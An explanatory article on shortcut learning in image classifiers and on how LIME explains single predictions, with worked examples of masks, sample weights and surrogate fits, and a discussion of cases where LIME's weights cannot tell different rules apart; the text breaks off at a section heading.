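# LIME explanations of image classifiers and other tests of whether a network learned the right rule

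## What does it mean for a network to have learned the right rule?

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against each label on a fixed list, such as "wolf" and "husky". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network can label nearly all of its test pictures correctly while depending on something irrelevant, such as the snow behind the wolves. Its accuracy then falls sharply on pictures where snow and wolves no longer appear together. One of the best-known ways to check for this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a 2016 method that hides parts of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. Other checks edit the pictures or examine the numbers inside the network.

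### Classifiers, training and held-out accuracy

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In the example in Stanford's (2025) computer vision lecture slides, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 3,072 numbers in all. The classifier turns these into ten scores, one for each class. The simplest way to compute a score is to multiply each input number by a weight, then add up the products and a constant. Each class has its own weights and constant, so ten classes need 30,720 weights and ten constants. A neural network stacks many such steps with a simple nonlinear operation between them, so that later steps work on combinations of pixels. A final formula usually converts the scores, s₁ to s₁₀, into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(sₖ) divided by the sum of exp(s₁) through exp(s₁₀).

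Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a labelled picture and computes a loss, commonly −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nothing in the procedure specifies what a wolf is, so the network can lower the loss by using any feature of the pictures that helps predict the label.

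A large network can also lower the loss by memorising its training pictures. To catch this, developers keep some pictures out of training and measure held-out accuracy, the share of those pictures the network classifies correctly. CIFAR-10, the collection in Stanford's example, has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Developers normally split a collection at random, so both parts come from the same source and have similar framing, lighting and backgrounds. High held-out accuracy is therefore good evidence that the network will do well on more pictures from that source, but weak evidence that it will do well on pictures from elsewhere.

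### A worked example

Suppose someone collects 500 photos of wolves and 500 of huskies. Snow appears in 475 of the wolf photos and 25 of the husky photos, so the presence or absence of snow matches the animal 95% of the time. The collector trains a network on 800 of the photos and holds out the other 200, keeping the same proportions in both sets. The rule "snow means wolf, no snow means husky", which ignores the animal, can then be tested on the held-out photos and on 200 new ones in which snow is equally common behind both animals.

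| Photo | Label under the snow rule | Held-out photos, same source | New photos, snow independent of the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | wolf (right) | 95 | 50 |
| Wolf without snow | husky (wrong) | 5 | 50 |
| Husky in snow | wolf (wrong) | 5 | 50 |
| Husky without snow | husky (right) | 95 | 50 |
| **Correct** | | **190 of 200 (95%)** | **100 of 200 (50%)** |

A coin toss would also get 50%. The rule and the animals are the same in both columns. The only change is that the background no longer depends on the animal. These numbers are invented, but LIME's inventors ran a real experiment with huskies, wolves and snow.

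### Spurious features and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The feature that a shortcut uses, here the snow, is a spurious feature. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training pictures. Some of those merely memorise the answers and fail on held-out pictures. Of the rules that also fit the held-out pictures, only some keep working when conditions change, and the rest are shortcuts.

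Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the point with a toy task in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Testing on new pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule a network learned. A standard three-layer network scored very well on such pictures but fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had learned to go by position. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture, so what a network learns depends on its design as well as its data.

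Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development but can drop sharply in use. They also complain that separate research communities study this problem under separate names, such as "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues unrelated to the sums, and "simplicity bias", the tendency of networks to prefer an easy cue when several would work.

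*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more exact definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but in deployment it adds none. For the photos, snow is spurious if it helps identify the animal in the collection even after accounting for the animal's appearance, but doesn't help elsewhere.

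Training can settle on snow even when the animal is in plain view. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), an ordinary classifier can use the spurious feature to fit most examples confidently, after which the loss on those examples flattens out and little remains to push the network towards the core feature. If p is the probability the network gives the correct label, the push on that label's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.5 when two labels are equally probable and only 0.01 once p reaches 0.99. In the invented collection, the snow rule fits 760 of the 800 training photos, and those 760 soon contribute almost nothing to further training. The other 40 still have a high loss, but the network can memorise them. It would then have perfect training accuracy and still score about 95% on held-out photos, while having learned very little about wolves.

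### Why accuracy does not identify the rule

Suppose a second rule goes by the animal instead of the snow. The animal is too blurred to recognise in 10% of the photos, whatever the background, and the rule guesses on those and is right on all the others. On held-out photos it scores 90% plus half of 10%, or 95%, the same as the snow rule. On photos where snow is independent of the animal, the animal rule still scores 95%, but the snow rule scores 50%.

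Ties like this are common. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell very different stories about it. His simplest example is a linear equation that predicts an outcome from five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations will usually have errors within 1% of the best. Of the three equations he wrote out as illustrations, two share no variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

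Later work defines the idea precisely. Let L(f) be the error of a model f on held-out data and L* the lowest error that any model of the same type achieves. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε contains every model with L(f) ≤ L* + ε. When ε is small, a developer who looks only at held-out accuracy has no grounds for choosing among these models.

Modern image classifiers also show this effect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks of one design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The networks averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photos, with a standard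 deviation of 2.4 points. The wider spread means that networks with nearly the same ordinary scores handled pictures differently, whereas the lower average could reflect a weakness that all 50 shared. A network's ordinary score also gave little indication of how it would do on the altered photos.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was about 86% in every pool, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Yet for up to about half of the test pictures, at least two networks of near-equal accuracy gave different labels. This figure describes the whole pool, because a picture counts even if only one network disagrees with the rest. Any two networks that are each right 86% of the time can disagree on at most 28% of pictures.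 Apicella and colleagues also found that networks which agreed on a label could differ in the pixels that seemed to matter most for it, though they caution that this does not prove that the underlying mechanisms differ.

The Rashomon effect concerns rules that score equally well, but sometimes a rule that uses a shortcut scores higher than the right rule. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases. Suppose a network classifies the invented photos by the animal where it is clear and by the snow where the animal is blurred. It gets 90% plus 95% of the remaining 10%, or 99.5%, which beats the pure animal rule on held-out photos. A developer who picks the network with the best score will therefore pick one that uses snow.

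### Right for what use?

Whether that choice is a mistake depends on which photos the network will classify. If snow is independent of the animal in those photos, the mixed rule scores 95%, no worse than the animal rule. If the pattern reverses and huskies are the ones in snow 95% of the time, the mixed rule drops to 90.5% and the pure snow rule to 5%. Even the pure snow rule would be tolerable for sorting the rest of the same photographer's archive, but on summer photos it would label every wolf a husky.

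*Spawrious* (2023), which presents a set of test images for spurious correlations, acknowledges that people use context too. It considers dependence on a feature harmful when the feature is enough by itself to trigger a label in the object's absence. By that standard, a classifier that labels an empty snowfield "wolf" has a harmful dependence on snow, but one that uses snow only to decide uncertain cases may not.

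Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means that neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it causes harm (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%); some papers raised more than one. These standards can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and a model could make good use of it.

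Generalisation is the standard closest to the wolf problem, but no rule works under every possible change, because one can always imagine a collection of pictures in which its correlation fails. Someone has to say which changes matter, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. A usable definition of "the right rule" is therefore relative to the conditions the network's developers have named. The network has learned the right rule if its labels depend on features that will still go with those labels under those conditions.

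### Three questions about a network

To test whether a network meets that standard, one can ask which parts of the input matter, what rule combines them, and what computation carries out that rule. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

One way to study a network is to ask which parts of the input influence its output. For a photo of a wolf in snow, the label may depend on the muzzle, the snow, or both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) places LIME in this category, along with heat maps, which colour a picture by how much each region contributed to the output. These methods can show that the snow matters, but they do not show how the network arrives at its answer.

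Two networks may use the same parts of an image but combine them differently. One could answer "wolf" when it detects either a wolf's muzzle or snow, and another only when it detects both. Both networks correctly label a wolf in snow, but only the first mislabels a husky in snow as a wolf. Hiding regions one at a time can mislead. In the photo of the wolf, covering only the snow or only the muzzle doesn't change the first network's label, even though that label depends entirely on those two things.

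Two networks can also compute the same rule in different ways. One "or" network might contain a unit that becomes active when either feature is present. Another might contain a unit that becomes active when both are absent, followed by a step that reverses the result. The two would give identical labels to every picture. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) includes this distinction in its idea of a full explanation, which needs a "what" (an algorithm that matches the network's behaviour and follows its internal steps) and a "where" (an account of which parts of the network carry out those steps). Tests of behaviour cover only the pictures that someone thought to try, while a correct account of the computation would also apply to the rest.

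Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against assuming that a network uses information just because the information is present in it. For example, a network's internal values might reveal whether a photo contains snow, even though the label does not depend on that information. Disabling a component and seeing the label change is stronger evidence, because it shows that the output depends on that component. But it does not show what the component does, and the size of the change can mislead because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss.

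## How does LIME explain one image prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each region of a picture raised or lowered a classifier's score for one class. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It is model-agnostic, meaning it is designed to work with any classifier, so it uses only the input pictures and output scores. The explanation is interpretable because it is a short list of regions with a number, or attribution, for each. It is local because it applies to one prediction and to pictures much like the one in question, so a feature that matters in this photo may not matter in most others.

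LIME makes many copies of the photo with different patches hidden, then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's score from which patches are visible. This formula, called the surrogate model, imitates the classifier on images similar to that photo. The 2016 paper and the standard software differ in several details. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings.

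### Superpixels and masks

LIME's patches are superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. LIME could hide single pixels instead, but a class usually depends on many pixels together. Altering a few at random would hardly change the score, as Verena Haunschmid points out in the image section of the textbook chapter *LIME*.

Any standard segmentation algorithm can divide the image into superpixels. LIME's software uses quickshift by default, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around the densest regions. A common alternative, SLIC, sorts the same points into compact clusters. Neither algorithm uses any information about objects, so a single superpixel may contain both the tip of an ear and the snow behind it, and a different segmentation can change the explanation. Garreau and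 Mardaoui's photos had roughly 100 superpixels each.

A mask is a list that gives each superpixel a 1 (keep) or a 0 (hide). A photo with d superpixels has 2ᵈ possible masks. For 72 superpixels that is about 4.7 × 10²¹, far too many to try, so LIME draws a random sample. By default, the software draws 1,000 masks, and each superpixel independently has a 50% chance of being kept in each mask.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues first picked at random how many superpixels to keep, and then which ones, instead of tossing a coin for each. Their method produces nearly intact and nearly empty copies of the image about as often as half-hidden ones. With 100 superpixels, coin tosses would hide between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time.

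Both schemes hide several superpixels at once, so LIME can detect what a network depends on even if either a muzzle or snow alone is enough for it to output "wolf". Some copies hide both, and on those the output changes.

### Making the masked photos

To build a masked photo, LIME needs something to put where the hidden superpixels were. It prepares a replacement image of the same size and combines the two pixel by pixel. If pixel u belongs to superpixel j, then

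new value of u = zⱼ × (original value of u) + (1 − zⱼ) × (replacement value of u),

where zⱼ is the mask's entry for superpixel j. Since zⱼ is either 0 or 1, each pixel comes entirely from one image or the other.

In the 2016 paper, hidden superpixels are replaced with grey. By default, the software fills each one with its own average colour, though the user can choose a fixed colour such as black. Averaging removes detail but keeps the overall tint, so an evenly white patch of snow looks almost the same when hidden, and LIME can miss its importance.

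### Querying the classifier

LIME next runs the classifier on every masked photo and records the score for the class in question. Take a photo of a wolf in snow with only three superpixels: the animal (A), the snow (S) and the trees (T). Each letter equals 1 when its superpixel is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Suppose the classifier's wolf score follows the formula

f = 0.10 + 0.15A + 0.60S + 0.05AS.

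The score is 0.10 with everything hidden. The animal adds 0.15, the snow adds 0.60, and showing both adds another 0.05. The trees make no difference. LIME has access only to the scores this formula produces. With three superpixels, there are only eight masks, so we can list them all.

| Animal | Snow | Trees | Wolf score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
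| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

For a real photo, this is the slow step. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, an image network from Google. The time depends on the number of masks and the speed of the classifier, but not on the size of the training set, because LIME never uses the training data.

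### Weighting the samples

A copy with nearly everything hidden reveals little about how the classifier treats the original photo. LIME therefore gives each copy a sample weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original. (These are separate from the weights that the surrogate assigns to superpixels.) The 2016 paper uses an exponential kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where x is the original photo, z is the masked copy, D is a distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Measured on pixels, it is larger when the hidden patch is large or differs strongly from its replacement.

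The default software compares masks instead of pictures. It uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, here the mask and a list of all ones. If s of the d superpixels are hidden, this comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d). The sample weight is then

π = exp(−(cosine distance)² / (2ν²)),

with the bandwidth ν set to 0.25. For the three-superpixel photo the weights are as follows.

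| Hidden superpixels | Cosine distance | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0003 |

Garreau and Mardaoui point out that these weights depend only on the number of hidden superpixels. Hiding a small superpixel of sky therefore counts as the same distance from the original image as hiding one that covers the wolf's whole face.

The kernel also does less to keep the explanation local than the small example suggests. With 100 superpixels, a copy with half of them hidden has a weight of 0.50, and copies with 40 to 60 hidden have weights from 0.67 down to 0.34. Copies with only a few hidden superpixels would have weights near 1, but the default software decides which superpixels to hide by fair coin tosses, which almost never produce such copies. The explanation is therefore fitted mostly to photos with about half their superpixels missing.

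### Fitting the surrogate model

LIME now has a list of masks, each with a score and a sample weight. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a photo x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here f is the classifier and G is a family of simple models, such as linear formulas or small decision trees. L measures how poorly a candidate g matches the classifier near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total smallest. A more complex g can imitate the classifier more closely but is harder to read, so the objective balances faithfulness against simplicity.

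For images, G contains linear models. Each superpixel has a weight, and the surrogate's prediction is a constant, called the intercept, plus the weights of the visible superpixels. The unfaithfulness is the weighted squared loss,

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

summed over all the masked copies. A copy with a sample weight of 0.24 counts about a quarter as much as the untouched photo.

The fit is easiest to follow if all eight masks in the example count equally. Each superpixel's weight is then a difference between two averages. The wolf score averages 0.575 over the four copies that show the animal and 0.40 over the four that don't, so the animal's weight is 0.175. The averages for the snow are 0.80 and 0.175, which gives 0.625. For the trees both averages are 0.4875, so their weight is 0. The best intercept is 0.0875, and the surrogate model is

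g = 0.0875 + 0.175A + 0.625S.

For the original photo, the surrogate predicts 0.0875 + 0.175 + 0.625 = 0.8875, while the classifier's score is 0.90. The error comes from the 0.05 that the classifier adds only when animal and snow are both visible. A sum of separate contributions can't represent a joint effect, so the fit adds 0.025 to each of the two weights and lowers the intercept by 0.0125. This leaves the surrogate 0.0125 too high or too low on every mask.

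With the default sample weights, the same eight masks give 0.188 for the animal, 0.638 for the snow, 0.0004 for the trees and an intercept of 0.069. The fitted prediction for the original photo rises to 0.896 because copies that resemble it now count more in the fit. In both versions, the snow has more than three times the weight of the animal.

### Keeping the explanation short

A list of 100 weights is too long for most people to take in, so the 2016 paper allows at most K superpixels to have nonzero weights. Formally, Ω is infinite for any surrogate that exceeds this limit and zero for the rest. Finding the best surrogate under this rule would mean comparing every possible choice of K superpixels, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten out of 100.

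Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximate method they call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a standard method that adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When λ is large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, superpixels enter the model one by one, usually starting with those most closely related to the score. K-Lasso stops at K superpixels, discards their Lasso weights, and fits new ones by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

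In the three-superpixel example with equal sample weights, snow enters first, the animal enters second, and the trees never enter. The second fit is necessary because the penalty shrinks the weights it keeps. Just before the animal enters, the snow's weight is only 0.45. Refitting restores it to 0.625 if K is 1, and gives the surrogate above if K is 2. According to the textbook chapter, LIME in practice minimises only the loss, and the user sets the complexity beforehand by choosing K.

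The default software uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This pulls weights towards zero but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, so the software keeps a weight for every superpixel and shortens the list only when it displays the result. The penalty's multiplier λ is 1, which has little effect when there are many samples. With 1,000 masks, each of the eight different masks in the example appears about 125 times, and the penalty lowers the snow's weight only from 0.638 to 0.632. With one copy of each mask, the weight would fall to 0.28. Garreau and Mardaoui ignore the penalty in their analysis because 1,000 samples far outnumber 100 superpixels.

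### The 2016 paper and the default software

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) | Default software, per Garreau and Mardaoui |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Masks | random number of superpixels kept, then a random choice of which | each superpixel kept with probability 1/2 |
| Number of masks | chosen by the user | 1,000 |
| Hidden superpixels | grey | average colour of the superpixel |
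| Distance | L2 | cosine, between masks |
| Sample weight | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/2ν²), with ν = 0.25 |
| Surrogate model | K-Lasso | ridge regression, with λ = 1 |

The bandwidth is on a different scale in the two formulas, so the software's 0.25 corresponds to a σ of about 0.35 in the 2016 version, if we ignore the difference in distance measures.

Recent papers use LIME with different settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) still describes quickshift, average-colour replacement and ridge regression as the defaults. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier of scanned documents, with black replacement, Euclidean (L2) distance between masks and no penalty on the weights. They tried between 100 and 8,000 masks per page. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studies networks that predict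 people's judgments of image authenticity. It used SLIC with at most 150 superpixels and 1,200 masks, and kept each superpixel with probability 0.7, so a typical copy was missing 30% of its superpixels instead of half.

Papers differ even on what the ones and zeros mean. *Inpainting Insights* writes 1 for a hidden superpixel. Under that convention, the equal-weight fit above would have an intercept of 0.8875 and a snow weight of −0.625, because hiding the snow lowers the wolf score by 0.625 on average. The surrogate's predictions are the same under either convention, but a reader who assumed the wrong one would take the snow for evidence against "wolf".

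### Displaying the result

The last step is to turn the weights back into a picture. By default, the software highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights on the original photo. It can also use another colour for superpixels with negative weights, which lowered the score. In Haunschmid's example, Inception V3, a later version of the Google network, labelled a bowl of home-made bread "bagel" with probability 0.77. The explanation colours the superpixels that raised the bagel score green and those that lowered it red.

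A highlighted photo doesn't show how large the weights are. In the weighted fit without a penalty, the trees have a weight of 0.0004 and the snow has a weight of 0.638, but a display of the top five positive superpixels can outline both in the same way. Anyone using LIME to look for a shortcut should therefore also read the weights, or colour the superpixels by weight to make a heat map.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photo for which Inception's three most probable classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). LIME explains each class separately, so they produced three pictures, with K set to 10. Each picture showed superpixels that counted towards one class, with the rest of the photo greyed out. The guitar was acoustic, but the explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar.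 Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the mistake was reasonable, and that seeing this should increase a user's trust in the network.

LIME supports only part of that conclusion. The weights are evidence that the electric-guitar score tends to be higher when the fretboard is visible. The idea that the network confused one kind of fretboard with the other is an interpretation by people who know what guitars look like. It is plausible, but the test didn't check it, because the masks only hid the fretboard and never replaced it with a different kind.

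*Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an O'Reilly article by LIME's inventors, explains Inception's top three classes for an image of a tree frog holding a heart. The top class was "tree frog", and its explanation consisted mainly of the frog's face. "Pool table" came second, apparently because the frog's eyes and hands looked like billiard balls on a green background. "Balloon" came third, and its explanation highlighted the red heart.

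Each of these pictures explains a single prediction, so someone judging a whole classifier has to look at several. Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a way to choose which ones to show.

### Rules that superpixels cannot express

LIME can describe a classifier's behaviour only in terms of which superpixels are visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the 2016 paper, giving the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The tint covers the whole photo, so hiding a third of the superpixels leaves the rest as brown as before. If the score depends on the average tint, greying out superpixels lowers it a little each time, and LIME spreads small weights over the entire photo. If hidden superpixels are filled with an average colour instead, they stay brown too, and the score may not change at all. Neither result would show a user that the classifier relies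 on the sepia tint. The same difficulty applies to any property of the whole photo, such as overall brightness or sharpness.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a second limit, which comes from using a linear surrogate. If the classifier's score depends on combinations of superpixels, even among copies close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the classifier's scores on the masked copies and showing the user the result. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in those scores that the surrogate reproduces. In the wolf example with equal sample weights, R² is 0.999 because the joint effect of animal and snow is small.

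The network that outputs "wolf" for either a muzzle or snow is a harder case. Let its score be 1 if at least one of the two is visible and 0 if both are hidden. With equal sample weights, LIME gives each a weight of 0.5 and sets the intercept at 0.25. This identifies the two patches that matter, but the surrogate predicts an impossible probability of 1.25 for the original photo, and R² falls to 0.67.

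## What do LIME's weights measure?

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same photo give slightly different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that with enough masks the weights settle around fixed values, and they derived those values. A superpixel's weight is roughly the average rise in the classifier's score when that superpixel becomes visible, taken over copies of the photo with about half of the other superpixels hidden. For simple rules one can calculate the weights by hand, and some very different rules have the same weights.

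### How many masks are enough?

The theorem covers any classifier with bounded scores, such as probabilities, and omits the small ridge penalty. The limit depends on the classifier, the photo and the user's settings (the superpixels, the replacement image and the bandwidth), but not on the random draw.

Garreau and Mardaoui also give a number of masks that is enough to bring the weights within a chosen distance of the limit with a chosen probability. Halving the distance quadruples this number. It also grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by at least 128. A narrow bandwidth ν adds a factor of exp(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default of 0.25. For 100 superpixels the formula gives more than 10⁴⁸ masks, although only about 10³⁰ different masks exist. The theorem therefore guarantees that the weights converge, but it gives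 no useful estimate of how many masks this takes.

Far fewer masks seem to be enough in practice. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) studied a close relative of LIME's regression that weights every mask equally and uses masks in complementary pairs. They proved that the number of masks it requires grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The remaining error depends on how far the model's score is from a sum of separate contributions. On eight tabular datasets with 8 to 241 features, 20 masks per feature gave a median squared error of at most 0.12% of the squared size of the true values. The same ratio for 100 superpixels would mean 2,000 masks, twice LIME's default. But image networks may be less additive than models of tabular data, and Telnoff and colleagues found that finely divided document images needed many more masks than coarsely divided ones.

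### The formula for a weight

The limit is simplest when the bandwidth is very large, so that all masked copies count equally. The weight of superpixel j is then

βⱼ = 2 × (E[f | j visible] − E[f]).

E[f] is the classifier's average score over all masks, and E[f | j visible] is its average over the masks that keep j. Each superpixel is visible in half of the masks, so E[f] is midway between the average with j visible and the average with j hidden. The formula therefore equals the difference between those two averages. The same calculation gave the snow in the three-superpixel wolf photo its equal-weight value of 0.625.

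Although the default bandwidth is not large, the weighting has little effect when there are many superpixels, because almost every copy has about half of them hidden. With 100 superpixels, the default sample weights have nearly the same effect as keeping each superpixel with probability 0.508 instead of 0.5. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compared LIME's default weighting with equal weighting numerically and found that a given change in the classifier's scores can move the explanation by about as much under either.

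*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that game theorists already called the equal-weight version the Banzhaf value, which generalises a measure of voters' power. The voting interpretation also applies to a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 and never switches from 1 to 0 when more of the photo is shown. A superpixel's weight is then the probability that it decides the output when separate coin tosses determine whether each of the others is visible.

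### Rules that need several superpixels

To check that LIME makes sense on rules simple enough to analyse, Garreau and Mardaoui studied a shape detector for greyscale images. It outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the shape is present in the image and spans p superpixels, and LIME hides superpixels by blacking them out, the detector outputs 1 only when all p are visible.

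A random mask keeps all p with probability 1/2ᵖ, so E[f] = 1/2ᵖ. If one of them is already visible, only p − 1 coin tosses remain and the average rises to 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. The formula gives each of the p superpixels a weight of

2 × (1/2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1/2ᵖ) = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹.

Keeping any other superpixel leaves the average unchanged, so its weight is 0. Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks each, gave weights close to these predictions.

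So LIME found the right superpixels, but the sizes of their weights are harder to interpret. The table also gives the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the untouched image, for which the detector's actual output is 1.

| Superpixels needed | Weight of each | Surrogate's prediction for the original | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
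| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A superpixel can therefore have a small weight even when the classifier needs it. If the rule requires ten superpixels, hiding any one of them lowers the score from 1 to 0, yet each has a weight of only 0.002 because only about one mask in 1,024 shows all ten. In a run with 1,000 masks, there is more than a one-in-three chance that no mask shows all ten and every weight is 0.

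The weights also depend on where the segmentation places the borders between superpixels. If a sliver of the shape crosses into a neighbouring superpixel, the main superpixel's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, and the neighbour also gets 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui note that this happens however small the sliver is.

### Different rules with the same weights

In the next example, only two superpixels in a photo matter, a wolf's muzzle and some snow. The table compares four rules a network might have learned, with all masks counting equally.

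| Rule for "wolf" | Score: neither visible | Muzzle only | Snow only | Both | LIME weights (muzzle, snow) | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.67 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Of the top two rules, only "either suffices" mislabels a husky in snow as a wolf, but on the wolf photo LIME's fits to the two rules have identical weights and the same R². Only the intercept differs, and LIME's standard picture doesn't show it. A user who sees the muzzle and the snow highlighted can tell that both affect the score, but not whether snow alone is enough.

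The "exactly one" rule gets weights of zero although it depends only on the muzzle and the snow. Showing the snow raises the score when the muzzle is hidden and lowers it by the same amount when the muzzle is visible, so the two effects cancel. The reverse rule, "both or neither", outputs 1 for the original photo and also gets weights of zero for the same reason.

R² helps with some of these cases. Telnoff and colleagues treat an R² near 0 as a sign that the explanation is unreliable, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* interprets each LIME map alongside a measure of the surrogate's fit. If the classifier's score hardly varies across masked copies, weights near zero mean that hiding parts of the photo makes little difference. If the score varies a lot and R² is still near 0, the classifier depends on combinations of parts that the weights don't capture.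 But R² cannot distinguish "both needed" from "either suffices", the distinction that matters most for the husky.

A few more queries can tell these rules apart. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify explanation methods by how much of these joint effects they include. Methods at one extreme measure the effect of adding a feature to an empty input, and methods at the other measure the effect of removing it from the complete input. If both features are needed, adding the snow to an empty picture raises the score by 0, and removing it from the full photo lowers the score by 1. If either feature suffices, the two values are 1 and 0. They are 0.5 and 0.5 if each feature adds half, and 1 and −1 if the rule is "exactly one", since removing the snow then raises the score.

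An explanation can also give the pair its own number, the interaction. This is the score with both superpixels visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It is 1 for "both needed", −1 for "either suffices", 0 for "each adds half" and −2 for "exactly one". Including interactions makes the explanation longer, since 100 superpixels form 4,950 pairs, and some rules involve three or more superpixels at once.

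Fumagalli and colleagues describe a language model that rated the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the rating when added by itself and raised it on average when other words were present, because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". A single number for "but" would not show that its effect depended on the other words.

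Other attribution methods have similar trouble with logical rules. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained small networks on short sequences of symbols, with labels that followed AND, OR and "exactly one" rules. Some symbols did not affect the label, so a good explanation should have ranked them below every symbol the rule needed. They tested 14 methods, though not LIME, and none captured all the needed information in every setting. They argue that combining interactions into one score per input loses important information, and that scores for pairs of inputs made it easier to tell the rules apart.

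### Linear classifiers and the replacement image

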